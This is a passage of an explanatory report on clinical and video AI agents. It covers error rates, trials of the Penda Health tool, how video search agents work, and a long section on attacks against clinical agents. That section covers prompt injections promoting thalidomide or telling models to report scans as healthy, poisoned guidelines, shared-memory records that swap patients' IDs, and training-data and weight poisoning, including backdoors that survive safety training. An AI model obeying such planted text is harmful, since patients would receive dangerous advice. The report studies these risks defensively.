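Checks at each step can do more. If a check caught and corrected half of the errors in the ten-step example, each step would be right 99% of the time and about 90% of tasks would be faultless. If it caught and corrected four in five, about 96% of tasks would be faultless. These figures assume that the check adds no errors of its own. A simple software check can compare the drugs named in a note with the orders in the record and flag any that are missing, but it can't determine whether the agent should have considered another drug.

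For questions of judgement, a second model can review the first one's answer. Wu and colleagues tried several such arrangements with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Review by a different model gave a combined benchmark score 2.6 percentage points higher than having a model review its own answer. This is consistent with models from different companies making partly different mistakes. But the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and some combinations did worse than the best single model.

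### False statements already in the record

Careful reading doesn't protect an agent if the record is wrong. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and elsewhere tested this in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 9 February 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, they analysed more than a million prompts across nine leading models. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the models were given altered discharge summaries, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios that clinicians had validated.

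Accounts differ on the size of the study. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* and Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* both report 20 models, and HealthExec reports more than 3.4 million prompts.

The models were more easily misled by the discharge summaries than by social media. HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026) reports that rate for the altered notes. HealthExec quotes Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, as saying that a claim's wording influenced the models more than its correctness. This is a particular problem in medicine, where false entries are usually written in the same professional language as true ones. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* found that larger models tended to be harder to mislead, with exceptions.

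The 47% applies only when a false recommendation is present. If one discharge summary in 200 contained one, a model with this rate would pass it on in about 2 of every 1,000 summaries it read. The true frequency depends on the hospital's records. Invented advice may also be easier to spot than an ordinary mistake. A drug the patient stopped taking last month looks plausible in a medicine list, and it would take another source, such as pharmacy data, to show that the entry is out of date.

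### Comparison with clinicians

Clinicians make many errors too. The best evidence on what an AI tool changes in practice comes from Penda Health in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers. These officers have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o and reads the record as the clinician types. It shows green if it finds no problem and yellow for moderate concerns. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but may ignore the advice. The tool can't order or prescribe anything.

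Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to about half of its clinicians. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had it then graded the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply the following absolute rates:

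| Type of error | Visits without AI Consult | Visits with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% |

These rates are high partly because an "error" could be a missing follow-up plan as well as a wrong drug. The graders agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors, so the absolute rates are uncertain. The difference between the groups is more reliable, since the graders were equally strict with both. But they saw only the written record, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in documentation rather than care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

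Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the rollout. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but in three cases it failed to suggest a safer course, including one in which a woman in early pregnancy received a drug she should not have had. One patient in each group died after the software generated red alerts that might have prevented the death. The clinician without access to the tool could not see the alerts, and it is unclear whether the other clinician saw them. A week later, patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they still felt unwell.

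*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial designed to measure health outcomes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged from events such as death or unresolved symptoms. The paper was published on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

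Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw clinicians with the tool and 24 saw clinicians without it. Michigan Public (2026) reported the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool. The trial did not establish a benefit to patients' health, and it makes a large one unlikely.

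The trial did find that experts reviewing 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run, although the tool did not significantly change how often feverish patients received antibiotics. The trial found no improvement in treatment of high blood pressure or child malnutrition. Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

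Six patients died and 27 went to hospital during the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. Even if the tool harmed none of the 4,693 patients, the true rate of harm could still be about 0.6 per 1,000, by the calculation used for the Utah pilot. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their trial could not detect rare severe harms.

In a randomised US study by Wu and colleagues, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases. The physicians scored higher when they could consult GPT-5.4 than when they had only conventional resources, but still lower than leading models working alone. They often left out the model's good recommendations. If they had adopted all of its suggestions, they would have scored higher than both their own plans and the model's, because each included things the other missed.

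This result favours the models on written plans for difficult outpatient cases. Both the physicians and the models received cases that others had already written up, so the result doesn't show that the models would do better with a patient in the room, where a doctor has to find out the facts first.

### From a test score to an injury rate

To estimate injuries from these error rates, a hospital would also need to know how often such cases arise, how many errors people catch, and how often an uncaught error leads to harm.

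The same test score can correspond to very different injury rates. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a hospital's agent answers 1,000 questions, 100 of them as difficult as those in a benchmark, and makes a potentially severe error on 10% of the difficult ones. If clinicians catch eight of these ten errors and a quarter of the rest injure someone, the hospital can expect 0.5 injuries per 1,000 questions. The expected number rises to 2.5 if nobody reviews the answers before they take effect, or if clinicians still catch 80% of the errors but 500 of the questions are difficult.

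The way cases are selected and edited can make error rates on a benchmark higher or lower than in practice. NOHARM contains questions that primary-care doctors chose to send to specialists, so error rates on routine questions may be lower. Wu and colleagues also added missing details to make the cases clear enough to assess. Real records often lack those details when an agent starts work, so error rates in practice may be higher.

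The quality of human review also varies. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when their own check would have shown it to be wrong, which is called automation bias. They also reject good advice. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the 1,000 red alerts that experts reviewed and ignored 23.2%. The experts judged most of the alerts to be sound, but considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

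An error harms a patient only if it affects what happens to them. A doctor may reject a wrong recommendation, or someone else may order a blood test that the agent omitted. An agent that can send orders itself removes the first of these safeguards. The Penda results therefore can't be applied directly to an agent that prescribes, because a Penda clinician still made every decision.

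## How can a clinical agent be attacked?

The errors described so far happen without anyone intending them. An attacker can cause one on purpose by changing something that a clinical agent takes in. There are five channels for this, which differ in who can reach them and in how many patients a single attack affects:

| Channel | Who can write to it | What an attacker could achieve | How long the effect lasts |
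|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The person typing, or software that alters the message on its way | Dangerous advice to one patient | Usually until the conversation ends |
| Images and documents | Patients, outside clinics, anyone who handles the file in transit | A missed tumour or a false statement in a summary | As long as agents read the file |
| Guidelines and tools | Publishers, library administrators, makers of connected tools | Wrong advice to every patient the guideline covers | Until someone corrects the source |
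| Shared memory | Any user whose requests the agent saves | One patient's data used for another | Until someone deletes the entry |
| Training data | Authors of web pages, staff who enter data, suppliers of models | Wrong advice from every copy of the model | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |

Researchers have tested attacks on all five, mostly in simulations and on models that newer ones have since replaced.

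### The conversation

Patients can lie to an agent about their symptoms, as they can to a doctor. They can also try to get the model to ignore its standing instructions, which security researchers call jailbreaking. Other attackers tamper with an honest patient's message before it reaches the model, for example through a malicious browser extension. The patient has no reason to suspect this because her question looks normal on her screen.

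*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated this kind of tampering in 12 scenarios. In each, a patient describes a complaint and asks for treatment over six turns. At the third turn, the researchers' software added hidden text to the patient's message. Depending on the scenario, the text promoted red ginseng, an opioid painkiller or a drug that was dangerous for that patient. For a pregnant woman, for example, it promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. The researchers ran each scenario three times on three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

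The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with the added text and in 4 of 108 without it. Two turns later, the recommendation persisted in 75 of the 108 conversations. Claude 3 Haiku gave the unsafe recommendation in 30 of its 36 conversations but refused to recommend thalidomide every time. The other two models gave the unsafe recommendation in all of theirs. Ginseng accounted for 45 of the successful attacks, and there is less reason to refuse a herbal product than thalidomide. The result does not depend on the ginseng conversations, though, because the attacks also succeeded in 57 of the other 63.

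In a follow-up in October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried the thalidomide scenario five times on each of several larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug all five times, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so four times. This shows that the attack could work on the leading models of the time, but five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate of only about 50%, and repeating one scenario reveals little about others.

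A more resistant model might not have protected these patients, because malware that can rewrite a question in a patient's browser can probably also rewrite the answer she sees. The model's resistance matters more when the attacker controls only part of its input, such as a referral letter.

Hospitals also have little control over LLM use they don't know about. *Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), in which the German research centre EKFZ for Digital Health summarises a review in *Nature*, reports that clinical staff already use LLMs informally, often without official safeguards. If a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a personal chatbot account, the hospital can't check what other software is running in her browser.

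### The Doctronic test

Mindgard, a British company that sells AI security tools, tested conversational attacks on Doctronic's public chatbot in January 2026, shortly after Doctronic's renewal pilot began in Utah. It published its report in March. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, the testers got the chatbot to accept false medical information. The chatbot then tripled the usual dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, labelled methamphetamine an unrestricted treatment and repeated false claims about vaccines. Mindgard told Axios that it had reported the problem to Doctronic twice in January, and that Doctronic closed the support ticket within two days each time.

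Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's founder, replied in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* that the Utah system is structured differently, can't go beyond the pilot's drug list, and checks doses against outside databases. He told Axios that Doctronic excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin from all its programmes, whatever appears in a conversation. He also said that a user who manipulates one session does not change how the system works for anyone else. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed that the findings did not reflect the pilot system. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, answered that his company could not prove or disprove that a separate version existed.

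Mindgard has a commercial interest in alarming results, but Pavelle did not deny that the chatbot had produced unsafe text. His reply is convincing about opioids if ordinary software enforces the drug list, because a conversation could not then change the list. It is less convincing about whether a patient's answers call for a physician, a judgement that the pilot leaves to the AI. A man who takes a blood thinner and wants to avoid a delay could try to persuade the chatbot not to escalate his case. He would mainly endanger himself, and could do much the same by lying about his symptoms. A physician reviewing the renewal might notice something odd in the conversation, but in the pilot's third phase physicians would not read most renewals.

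### Images and documents

Hospitals often receive scans from elsewhere, on a disc or through a server, and may send them to an outside company's model for analysis. An attacker who can alter the file at any of these points can add text to the image. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested instructions telling the model to report that everything looks healthy. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed, clearly visible cancers, including CT scans, endoscopy pictures and photographs of melanomas. Across 594 attacks on four models from 2024, they placed the instruction in the image, the accompanying text or the preceding image.

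| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Against GPT-4o and Reka Core, attack text that a radiologist could easily overlook in a scan worked about as well as obvious text. A doctor who glances at the scan might therefore not notice the attack, although she might still see the tumour.

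The 594 attacks are repeated tests on the same 18 patients, so they cover less of the variety of real scans than the number suggests. The results also should not be applied directly to hospitals. A system that misses at least one in six obvious cancers without an attack, as the first column shows, is unsuitable for diagnosis, and specialised radiology software might respond differently to added text. The experiment does show that a file can give a model an instruction that a person looking only at the picture would miss.

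Some of the same researchers later tested attacks on surgical video. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) used 100 short clips and gave models eight kinds of task, such as finding a polyp or a surgical sponge. In their scenario, the attacker sits between the camera equipment and the model. False text shown throughout the clip reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80% to 50% and that of Qwen 2.5-VL, an open model, from 70% to 16%. Text shown only briefly usually reduced accuracy less.

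Zhang and colleagues also showed that an attacker could make a model miss real bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there. When the text said there was no bleeding, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised real bleeding in 77% of tests, down from 100%. When the text claimed bleeding in clips that showed none, Qwen 2.5-VL answered correctly in only 3% of tests, down from 70%.

The surgeon is watching the same video as the software, so a false report about bleeding would harm the patient only if she trusted the report over what she saw. The danger is greater for tasks the team has handed over to the software. If only the software counts the sponges, a wrong count could leave one inside the patient.

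An attacker can also use letters and notes, which requires no image editing. The Mount Sinai study found that a false recommendation in a discharge summary can mislead a model even if the summary contains no instruction addressed to the model. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) tests attacks that place instructions in the free-text fields of a patient's visit record, and in the descriptive data attached to X-rays that the system retrieves as similar cases. The X-ray data is harder for staff to monitor, since a doctor looking at an X-ray would not normally read the data attached to it.

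Adding a second agent may not help if both agents read the same altered record. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) examines medical systems in which several agents work from one record, so a passage planted in it reaches all of them. If the agents agree after reading that passage, their agreement would be weak evidence that the answer is right.

These studies also measure attack success differently. *Why Trust Your Agent?* counts an attack as successful if the output moves in the direction the attacker intended, which includes adding a field that the injected text requested. *The Model Knows Better* counts only cases that the system answered correctly before the attack and then changed to the attacker's chosen answer. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of 9,697 medical cases, reports separately how often an answer could cause serious clinical harm. The paper argues that ordinary attack success rates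 count such answers together with harmless obedience, such as a change of format.

### Guidelines and connected tools

An attacker would have to get a false guideline into the hospital's library, which might require an administrator's account or a supplier's help. If the agent searches the open literature, publishing a false document could be enough.

In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model would recognise such a document. They wrote 500 short hospital cases and gave 21 models two versions of the relevant guideline for each, one authentic and one with a single harmful or misleading change. The models had to pick the more trustworthy version. Across 10,500 choices, they picked the altered one 40.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best model, DeepSeek Reasoner, picked the authentic version in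 78.2% of cases.

The models did worst on the changes that matter most to patients. When someone had altered a dose or removed a drug warning, allergy information or a contraindication (a reason not to give a drug), the models chose the altered version 56% of the time. They chose a guideline marked as out of date in only 11.9% of cases. In about two thirds of the wrong choices, the model's explanation described the two versions as equivalent, so it had apparently missed the difference.

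The breakdown by type of change is less certain than the overall result. The published counts for the ten types add up to 12,002 choices and 5,616 failures, but Omar and colleagues report totals of 10,500 and 4,266 and do not explain the discrepancy. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

The order of the two documents had a larger effect than their content. The models chose the altered guideline 63% of the time when it came first and 18% of the time when it came second. In a real system the search software determines the order, so a hospital can't judge this risk by testing the model alone.

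The models in this experiment answered a single question with no tools, memory or search of their own, so they did not work as agents, despite the paper's title. Real agents also rarely receive two nearly identical guidelines with a request to find the false one. If a search returns only the altered version, the agent has nothing to compare it with and may be more likely to follow it. However, a hospital that controls who can edit its library may never have an altered version in it. The experiment measures only what happens after an attacker has altered a guideline, so it doesn't show how often an attacker would manage to do that.

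A connected tool poses a similar risk. If an agent reads foreign letters through a translation service, whoever controls the service can change a dose in the translation. The doctor would notice the change only if she could read the original.

### Memory shared across patients

Some agents save past requests and reuse them as examples for later ones. In a hospital, staff may share this memory because one doctor's question can help the agent answer another's. An attacker with an ordinary account can add a false record to the shared memory by asking questions that lead the agent to save it, even without access to the database where the memory is stored.

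*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) tests memory injection on agents including EHRAgent, a research system that answers questions about patient records. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) focuses on an electronic health record (EHR) agent whose memory all staff share. In its attack, a record planted in that memory makes the agent replace one patient's ID number with another's. A doctor who later asks about Mrs Smith's kidney function would receive Mr Jones's results under her name. The results would be real, so the doctor might notice the mistake only if they did not fit Mrs Smith.

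The attack works only if the agent saves the false record and later retrieves it for the question the attacker is targeting. The 2025 study measures these steps separately and also checks whether the agent gets worse at unrelated questions. If it does not, staff are unlikely to see a general decline that would alert them to the attack. In a hypothetical case where an attacker planted the record 80% of the time, and the agent then retrieved it and answered wrongly for half of later questions, 40% of those questions would get a wrong answer on average.

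The test conditions may favour the attacker. EHRAgent began with four genuine records in memory, and the researchers added 50 harmless requests for each pair of patients they wanted to confuse. A busy hospital would build up thousands of genuine records, some about the same patient as a false one, so the agent might retrieve the false record less often.

If the agent keeps retrieving the record, the effect continues after the conversation ends and can continue after the attacker's account is closed. Replacing the model would not remove the record, because the memory is stored outside the model. The hospital would have to find and delete the record, then work out which answers had relied on it.

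### Training data

Developers train models partly on text from the open web, where anyone can publish. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Alber and colleagues in which replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (words and parts of words) with medical misinformation made a model more likely to produce harmful medical text.

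In a training set of a trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 10 million tokens, or about 10,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. A company or government could publish that much, especially if an LLM wrote it, but the text would also have to get past the developer's filters.

An attacker can target the data used for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on real patient notes paired with either normal or harmful answers. GPT-4o recommended a vaccine for 99.5% of patients after fine-tuning on normal answers, but for 20.4% after fine-tuning on harmful ones. The share of patients for whom it suggested a dangerous drug combination rose from 0.5% to 60.2%.

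The damage barely showed in standard tests. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model trained on harmful drug examples scored 80.2%, compared with 80.8% for the normal version, so a hospital that checked only exam scores would have accepted either. But Yang and colleagues trained these models entirely on harmful examples, and an attacker would need to control the whole dataset to do that. Smaller shares of harmful examples had smaller effects.

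In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues review 41 security studies and reach a more worrying conclusion. They argue that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can be enough, however large the dataset. The two results may differ because the attacks differ. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which 100 examples taught a model to give biased answers whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Changing a model's vaccine advice for nearly everyone is a larger change and probably takes more examples.

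Abtahi and colleagues think the likely attacker is an insider who adds data as part of an ordinary job, such as a radiology technician or a staff member who enters records. They estimate that a hospital would typically need 6 to 12 months to discover the data poisoning, because the errors it causes look like normal variation between patients. They projected this from how hospitals work and did not measure real cases.

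A supplier could also alter the finished model. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, and the model still performed about as well on other medical tasks. Someone could publish such a model on a site where hospitals and software companies download free models. Further training might not repair the model. Goh and colleagues cite research by Anthropic, an American AI company, in which hidden behaviour survived the usual safety training.

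### Who would attack, and why

Drug seeking is the obvious motive for a patient to attack a clinical agent, but the agents that now prescribe offer little to someone looking for opioids. Pavelle told MedCity News, "I don't know that there's a large black market for statins." The motive would matter more if a state allowed an agent to handle painkillers or sedatives.

Other people have a financial reason to attack an agent. The ginseng scenarios in the study by Lee and colleagues resemble hidden advertising, and they were the most successful. All 45 attempts worked, and the recommendation was still there two turns later in 41 of them. A seller could profit from this without endangering anyone. A clinic could also profit by adding text to its own notes so that an insurer's agent approves a more expensive treatment. A login system would not stop this because the clinic already has permission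 to write those notes.

Zhang and colleagues name criminals who extort hospitals, and states that want to disrupt medical services, as possible attackers of surgical software. The criminals usually lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom. Corrupting an agent's advice could add pressure, because the hospital would have to find out which patients had received false answers. But locking files already brings in money, so many criminals may see no need for a new method. Clusmann and colleagues add malicious insiders. An employee with a grudge may know which guideline nobody checks, and can reach channels that an outsider can't.

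### Estimating the risk

Without records of real attacks, some security researchers break the problem down with attack trees. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. At some branches any one condition is enough, while at others the attacker needs all of them. The difference is large. Suppose that each of three independent conditions has a 20% chance of holding. The chance that at least one holds is

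1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%,

but the chance that all three hold is

0.2³ = 0.8%.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, drew such a tree for a hypothetical hospital assistant. To inject text into its conversation, an attacker needs only one of several openings, such as a stolen account or an infected device. To poison the model, he needs access to the training data, a hospital that is still retraining the model, and weak filtering, all at once. The researchers then scored four outcomes from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact, and multiplied the scores:

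| Outcome | Likelihood | Impact | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedure | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The scores are the researchers' own judgements, which they still plan to check with doctors and security specialists. "Likelihood" reflects how much knowledge and technical skill an attack requires, not how many people would want to carry it out, so an easy attack that benefits nobody would score higher than a difficult but profitable one. The score in the last row also looks too low for an agent that can prescribe. If the agent confuses two patients, it could prescribe penicillin to someone who is allergic to it.

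The method is more useful for showing where attacks overlap. A companion paper, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), found that many attacks of different kinds pass through a few shared points, such as the login system or the software that routes tasks between the model and its tools. A hospital that protects those points can block several attacks without predicting which one will come.

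None of these studies documents an injured patient. The researchers used simulated conversations, exam questions, and stored images and records. Abtahi and colleagues describe their scenarios as projections, "not documented incidents". An attack on a real hospital might go unrecognised, since a doctor who finds a wrong dose would normally suspect a mistake. The *Nature* review that EKFZ for Digital Health summarises recommends central units to look for AI incidents across many hospitals, where a pattern would be easier to see.

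Most of the experiments also end when the model produces its answer. To obtain thalidomide, a patient would still need someone to prescribe it and a pharmacist to dispense it, and either could stop the attack by refusing, but she could buy red ginseng without asking anyone.

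## How do video agents work, and how reliable are their answers?

The clinical agents discussed so far mostly read text. A video agent first has to turn footage into something it can search. It can miss an important event if it skips the frames that show it, leaves it out of its description, or fails to find the description later. Video-language models still score well below people on some recent tests. False alarms are a separate problem, because a system that judges 99% of ordinary clips correctly can still send far more false alerts than true ones.

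### From footage to an answer

NVIDIA, the American chip maker, publishes a blueprint for video search and summarization, a set of software components that other companies can build into their own products. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the blueprint describes an agent with tools for searching footage, summarising long recordings, fetching clips and questioning a video-language model. Suppose the railway station from the earlier example runs such a system, and a guard asks when a man with a red rucksack crossed platform 4. The first six steps happen before she asks:

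1. **Cutting.** The software divides the recording into short segments. According to NVIDIA's *Video Summarization*, standard video-language models can usually process less than a minute of video at a time.
2. **Selecting frames.** The model receives a sample of still frames from each segment. The test set-up in NVIDIA's *Video Summarization Performance* uses ten-second segments with 20 frames each.
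3. **Describing.** A video-language model writes a caption for each segment. The operator tells it beforehand what kind of place it is looking at and which events matter.
4. **Embedding.** Another model converts each segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Segments with similar content get similar lists.
5. **Transcribing sound.** Speech recognition turns any audible speech into text. NVIDIA's catalogue entry for the blueprint lists transcripts as an input to summaries, answers and alerts.
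6. **Indexing.** The system stores the captions and events in a database with their times, as NVIDIA's *Video Summarization Microservice* explains.
7. **Retrieving.** The software converts the guard's question into an embedding too, and looks for the segments whose embeddings are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, (q · v) / (|q| |v|), where q is the question's list and v the segment's. It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
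8. **Answering.** The agent checks the best matches against the question, according to NVIDIA, and then replies. If the reply includes times or clips, the guard can look for herself.

The captions matter most when the agent answers from them without returning to the video. NVIDIA's *VSS Blueprint Integration* describes them as documents that the system retrieves, as a chatbot retrieves pages from a library. NVIDIA's performance test limits the model's output to 100 tokens per segment, or about 75 words for ten seconds of footage. A caption of that length might mention a crowd on platform 4 but leave out the colour of one man's bag. The agent can recover that detail only if it finds the segment another way, such as through the segment's embedding, and asks the video-language model about it again.

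Summaries of live cameras depend entirely on stored captions, and NVIDIA still labels this feature experimental. A request can return an empty result because captioning had not started, or because the operator's instructions led the model to store nothing for that period. A guard could mistake this for a quiet night. When several agents share one system, the latest captioning instructions overwrite the earlier ones, and the other agents cannot see the change. If a colleague switches the instructions from falls to abandoned luggage, the first guard's summary may stop mentioning falls.

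### Detectors, models and agents

Older camera software uses an object detector, which contains no LLM. The detector draws a box around each thing it recognises and gives the box a label and a confidence score. The software then raises an alert when a preset condition is met, such as a "person" box crossing a line into a restricted area.

| | Object detector | Video-language model | Video agent |
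|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Individual frames | A short clip and a question | A request, plus many recordings or live feeds |
| Produces | Labelled boxes | Text about the clip | An answer, a report or an alert |
| Suits | Objects that it can name | Actions that a person can describe in words | Searches across cameras and hours |
| Typical failure | Takes one object for another | Omits or invents a detail | Retrieves the wrong segment, or none |

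A detector needs little enough computing power to run on most frames, but it can't easily distinguish a driver using a charging cable from a thief cutting it. A video-language model can attempt that distinction, but it needs much more computing power. NVIDIA offers two ways to combine them with alerts.

NVIDIA's *Alert Verification* describes a design in which a detector and a set of rules propose alerts, and a video-language model reviews the clip behind each one. The model can reject a false alarm, but it can't recover an incident the detector missed, because it never receives that clip. NVIDIA's *Real-Time Alert Workflow* describes a design in which the model itself checks the video segment by segment for an event the user has described, such as a worker without a safety vest. This second design covers many more kinds of event but needs more graphics processors.

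NVIDIA warns that the detector may also generate alerts faster than the model can check them, which would sharply increase the delay. For example, if the detector proposed 12 alerts a minute and the model checked 10, after an hour 120 alerts would be waiting, and a new one would wait 12 minutes. That would hardly matter for illegal dumping, but a warning about a weapon would arrive too late to be useful.

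NVIDIA's list of known issues includes ordinary software faults. The video-language model sometimes returns empty text, which makes verdicts incomplete or unreliable. The surrounding software accepts verdicts only in a fixed format, so it can record "verification failed" even when the model correctly rejected the alert. Reports may also be inaccurate.

### What the agents can trigger

In March, Brivo, which sells cloud-managed door locks and cameras, launched Eeva, which it markets as a video agent. The user types a rule, such as "Identify when a worker is not wearing a safety vest", and Eeva checks footage from existing cameras for matches. According to Brivo (2026), Eeva recognises these events with a video-language model, and the user can choose how often it checks and test the rule on past events first.

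Brivo's *Introducing Eeva* (2026) lists customers in property management, manufacturing, restaurants and vehicle charging, and also promotes the product for detecting shop theft. A British security firm uses Eeva to detect people trying to remove charging cables, and a Norwegian one uses it to detect rubbish left outside the bins at a housing complex. Both firms praise its accuracy, but the announcement gives no error rates.

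Eeva sends notifications, and customers can add "automated actions", which the announcement does not specify. Commercial Observer's *Security Company Brivo's Eeva Aims to Enhance Property Safeguards* (2026) reports that the notifications go to managers by text message or email. Brivo's Lee Miller says in the article that "we can call the police directly" during an incident, but he was describing the company's wider monitoring service, and it is unclear from the article whether Eeva can place the call itself.

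| System | Watches for | Can trigger |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, alert verification | Rule violations that a detector has flagged | A stored verdict that other software can act on |
| NVIDIA, real-time alerts | Events that the user describes | A notification to an operator |
| Brivo's Eeva | Events that the user describes | A text or email, plus any automated actions that the customer adds |

A notification leaves the decision to a person, so it is at level 0 or 1 of the autonomy scale that Shahriar and colleagues use. An automated action that needs no approval moves the system towards level 3.

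City governments use similar software for traffic and emergencies. NVIDIA's *AI Blueprint for Video Search and Summarization Now Available* describes a product from Linker Vision that reports floods and traffic accidents to 12 city departments. It covered 30,000 cameras at the time, with more than 50,000 planned by 2026. NVIDIA says it cut response times by "up to 80%", but this is a supplier's figure and gives only the best case.

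NVIDIA's documentation contains a sample request with the scenario "law enforcement" and the events "pulling over", "arrest" and "chasing". This is a demonstration for programmers and isn't evidence that any police force uses the system. Police researchers are studying the technology, though. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) has a co-author at the National Policelab AI in the Netherlands. The surgical tests by Zhang and colleagues used recorded clips, so they too are evidence of research interest, not of routine use in operating theatres.

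### Events that fall between frames

A system that takes 64 evenly spaced frames from an hour of video looks once every

3,600 / 64 ≈ 56 seconds.

If frames are 56.25 seconds apart, a five-second event that begins at a random moment has a 5 / 56.25, or about 9%, chance of appearing in one. The system therefore misses the event about 91% of the time, however good its model is. More generally, if frames are *T* seconds apart, the chance of missing an event that lasts *d* seconds is 1 − *d*/*T*, as long as *d* is shorter than *T*. With the same 56.25-second gap, a 30-second event has a 47% chance of being missed.

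Capturing one frame may not be enough either. A picture of a man on a station floor doesn't show whether he fell, sat down or was pushed.

Taking more frames solves much of this but uses many more tokens. NVIDIA's test setting of 20 frames per ten seconds gives 7,200 frames an hour, and a five-second event would appear in about ten of them. Each ten-second segment takes up about 9,000 tokens of visual input, so an hour from one camera needs about 3.2 million tokens, compared with fewer than 30,000 for 64 frames at the same number of tokens per frame.

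The interval between checks in a product like Eeva has the same effect. If a user sets the product to look at a few seconds of video every minute, it should notice a car that blocks a gate for five minutes, but it would often miss a thief who cuts a cable in 20 seconds. A customer who tests the rule only on past events that were long would not discover that it misses short ones.

Adaptive selection takes more frames from the parts of a video that seem most relevant to the question. With 64 frames for the hour, a system could spread 32 evenly and take the other 32 from the minute that looks most relevant. If it picks the right minute, it has a frame about every two seconds and will almost certainly capture a five-second event at least twice. If it picks the wrong minute, only the 32 evenly spaced frames can help, and the chance of missing the event rises from 91%, with all 64 evenly spaced,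 to about 96%. The method works well when an easily detected clue shows where to look, such as movement, a loud noise or a time mentioned in the question, but badly when there is no such clue, as when a hand slips a small item into a pocket.

The alert-verification design is adaptive in this sense because the detector decides which clips the expensive model examines. Another approach is to discard visual input that barely changes from frame to frame, which NVIDIA offers as a setting. In NVIDIA's test on warehouse footage, this reduced the model's delay by about 20% and its accuracy by about 1%. The average doesn't show which answers got worse, and a small loss could matter if it fell mainly on brief, rare events. *VideoMM* (2026) also proposes an adaptive method to make video models more efficient.

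### Seeing an event and leaving it out

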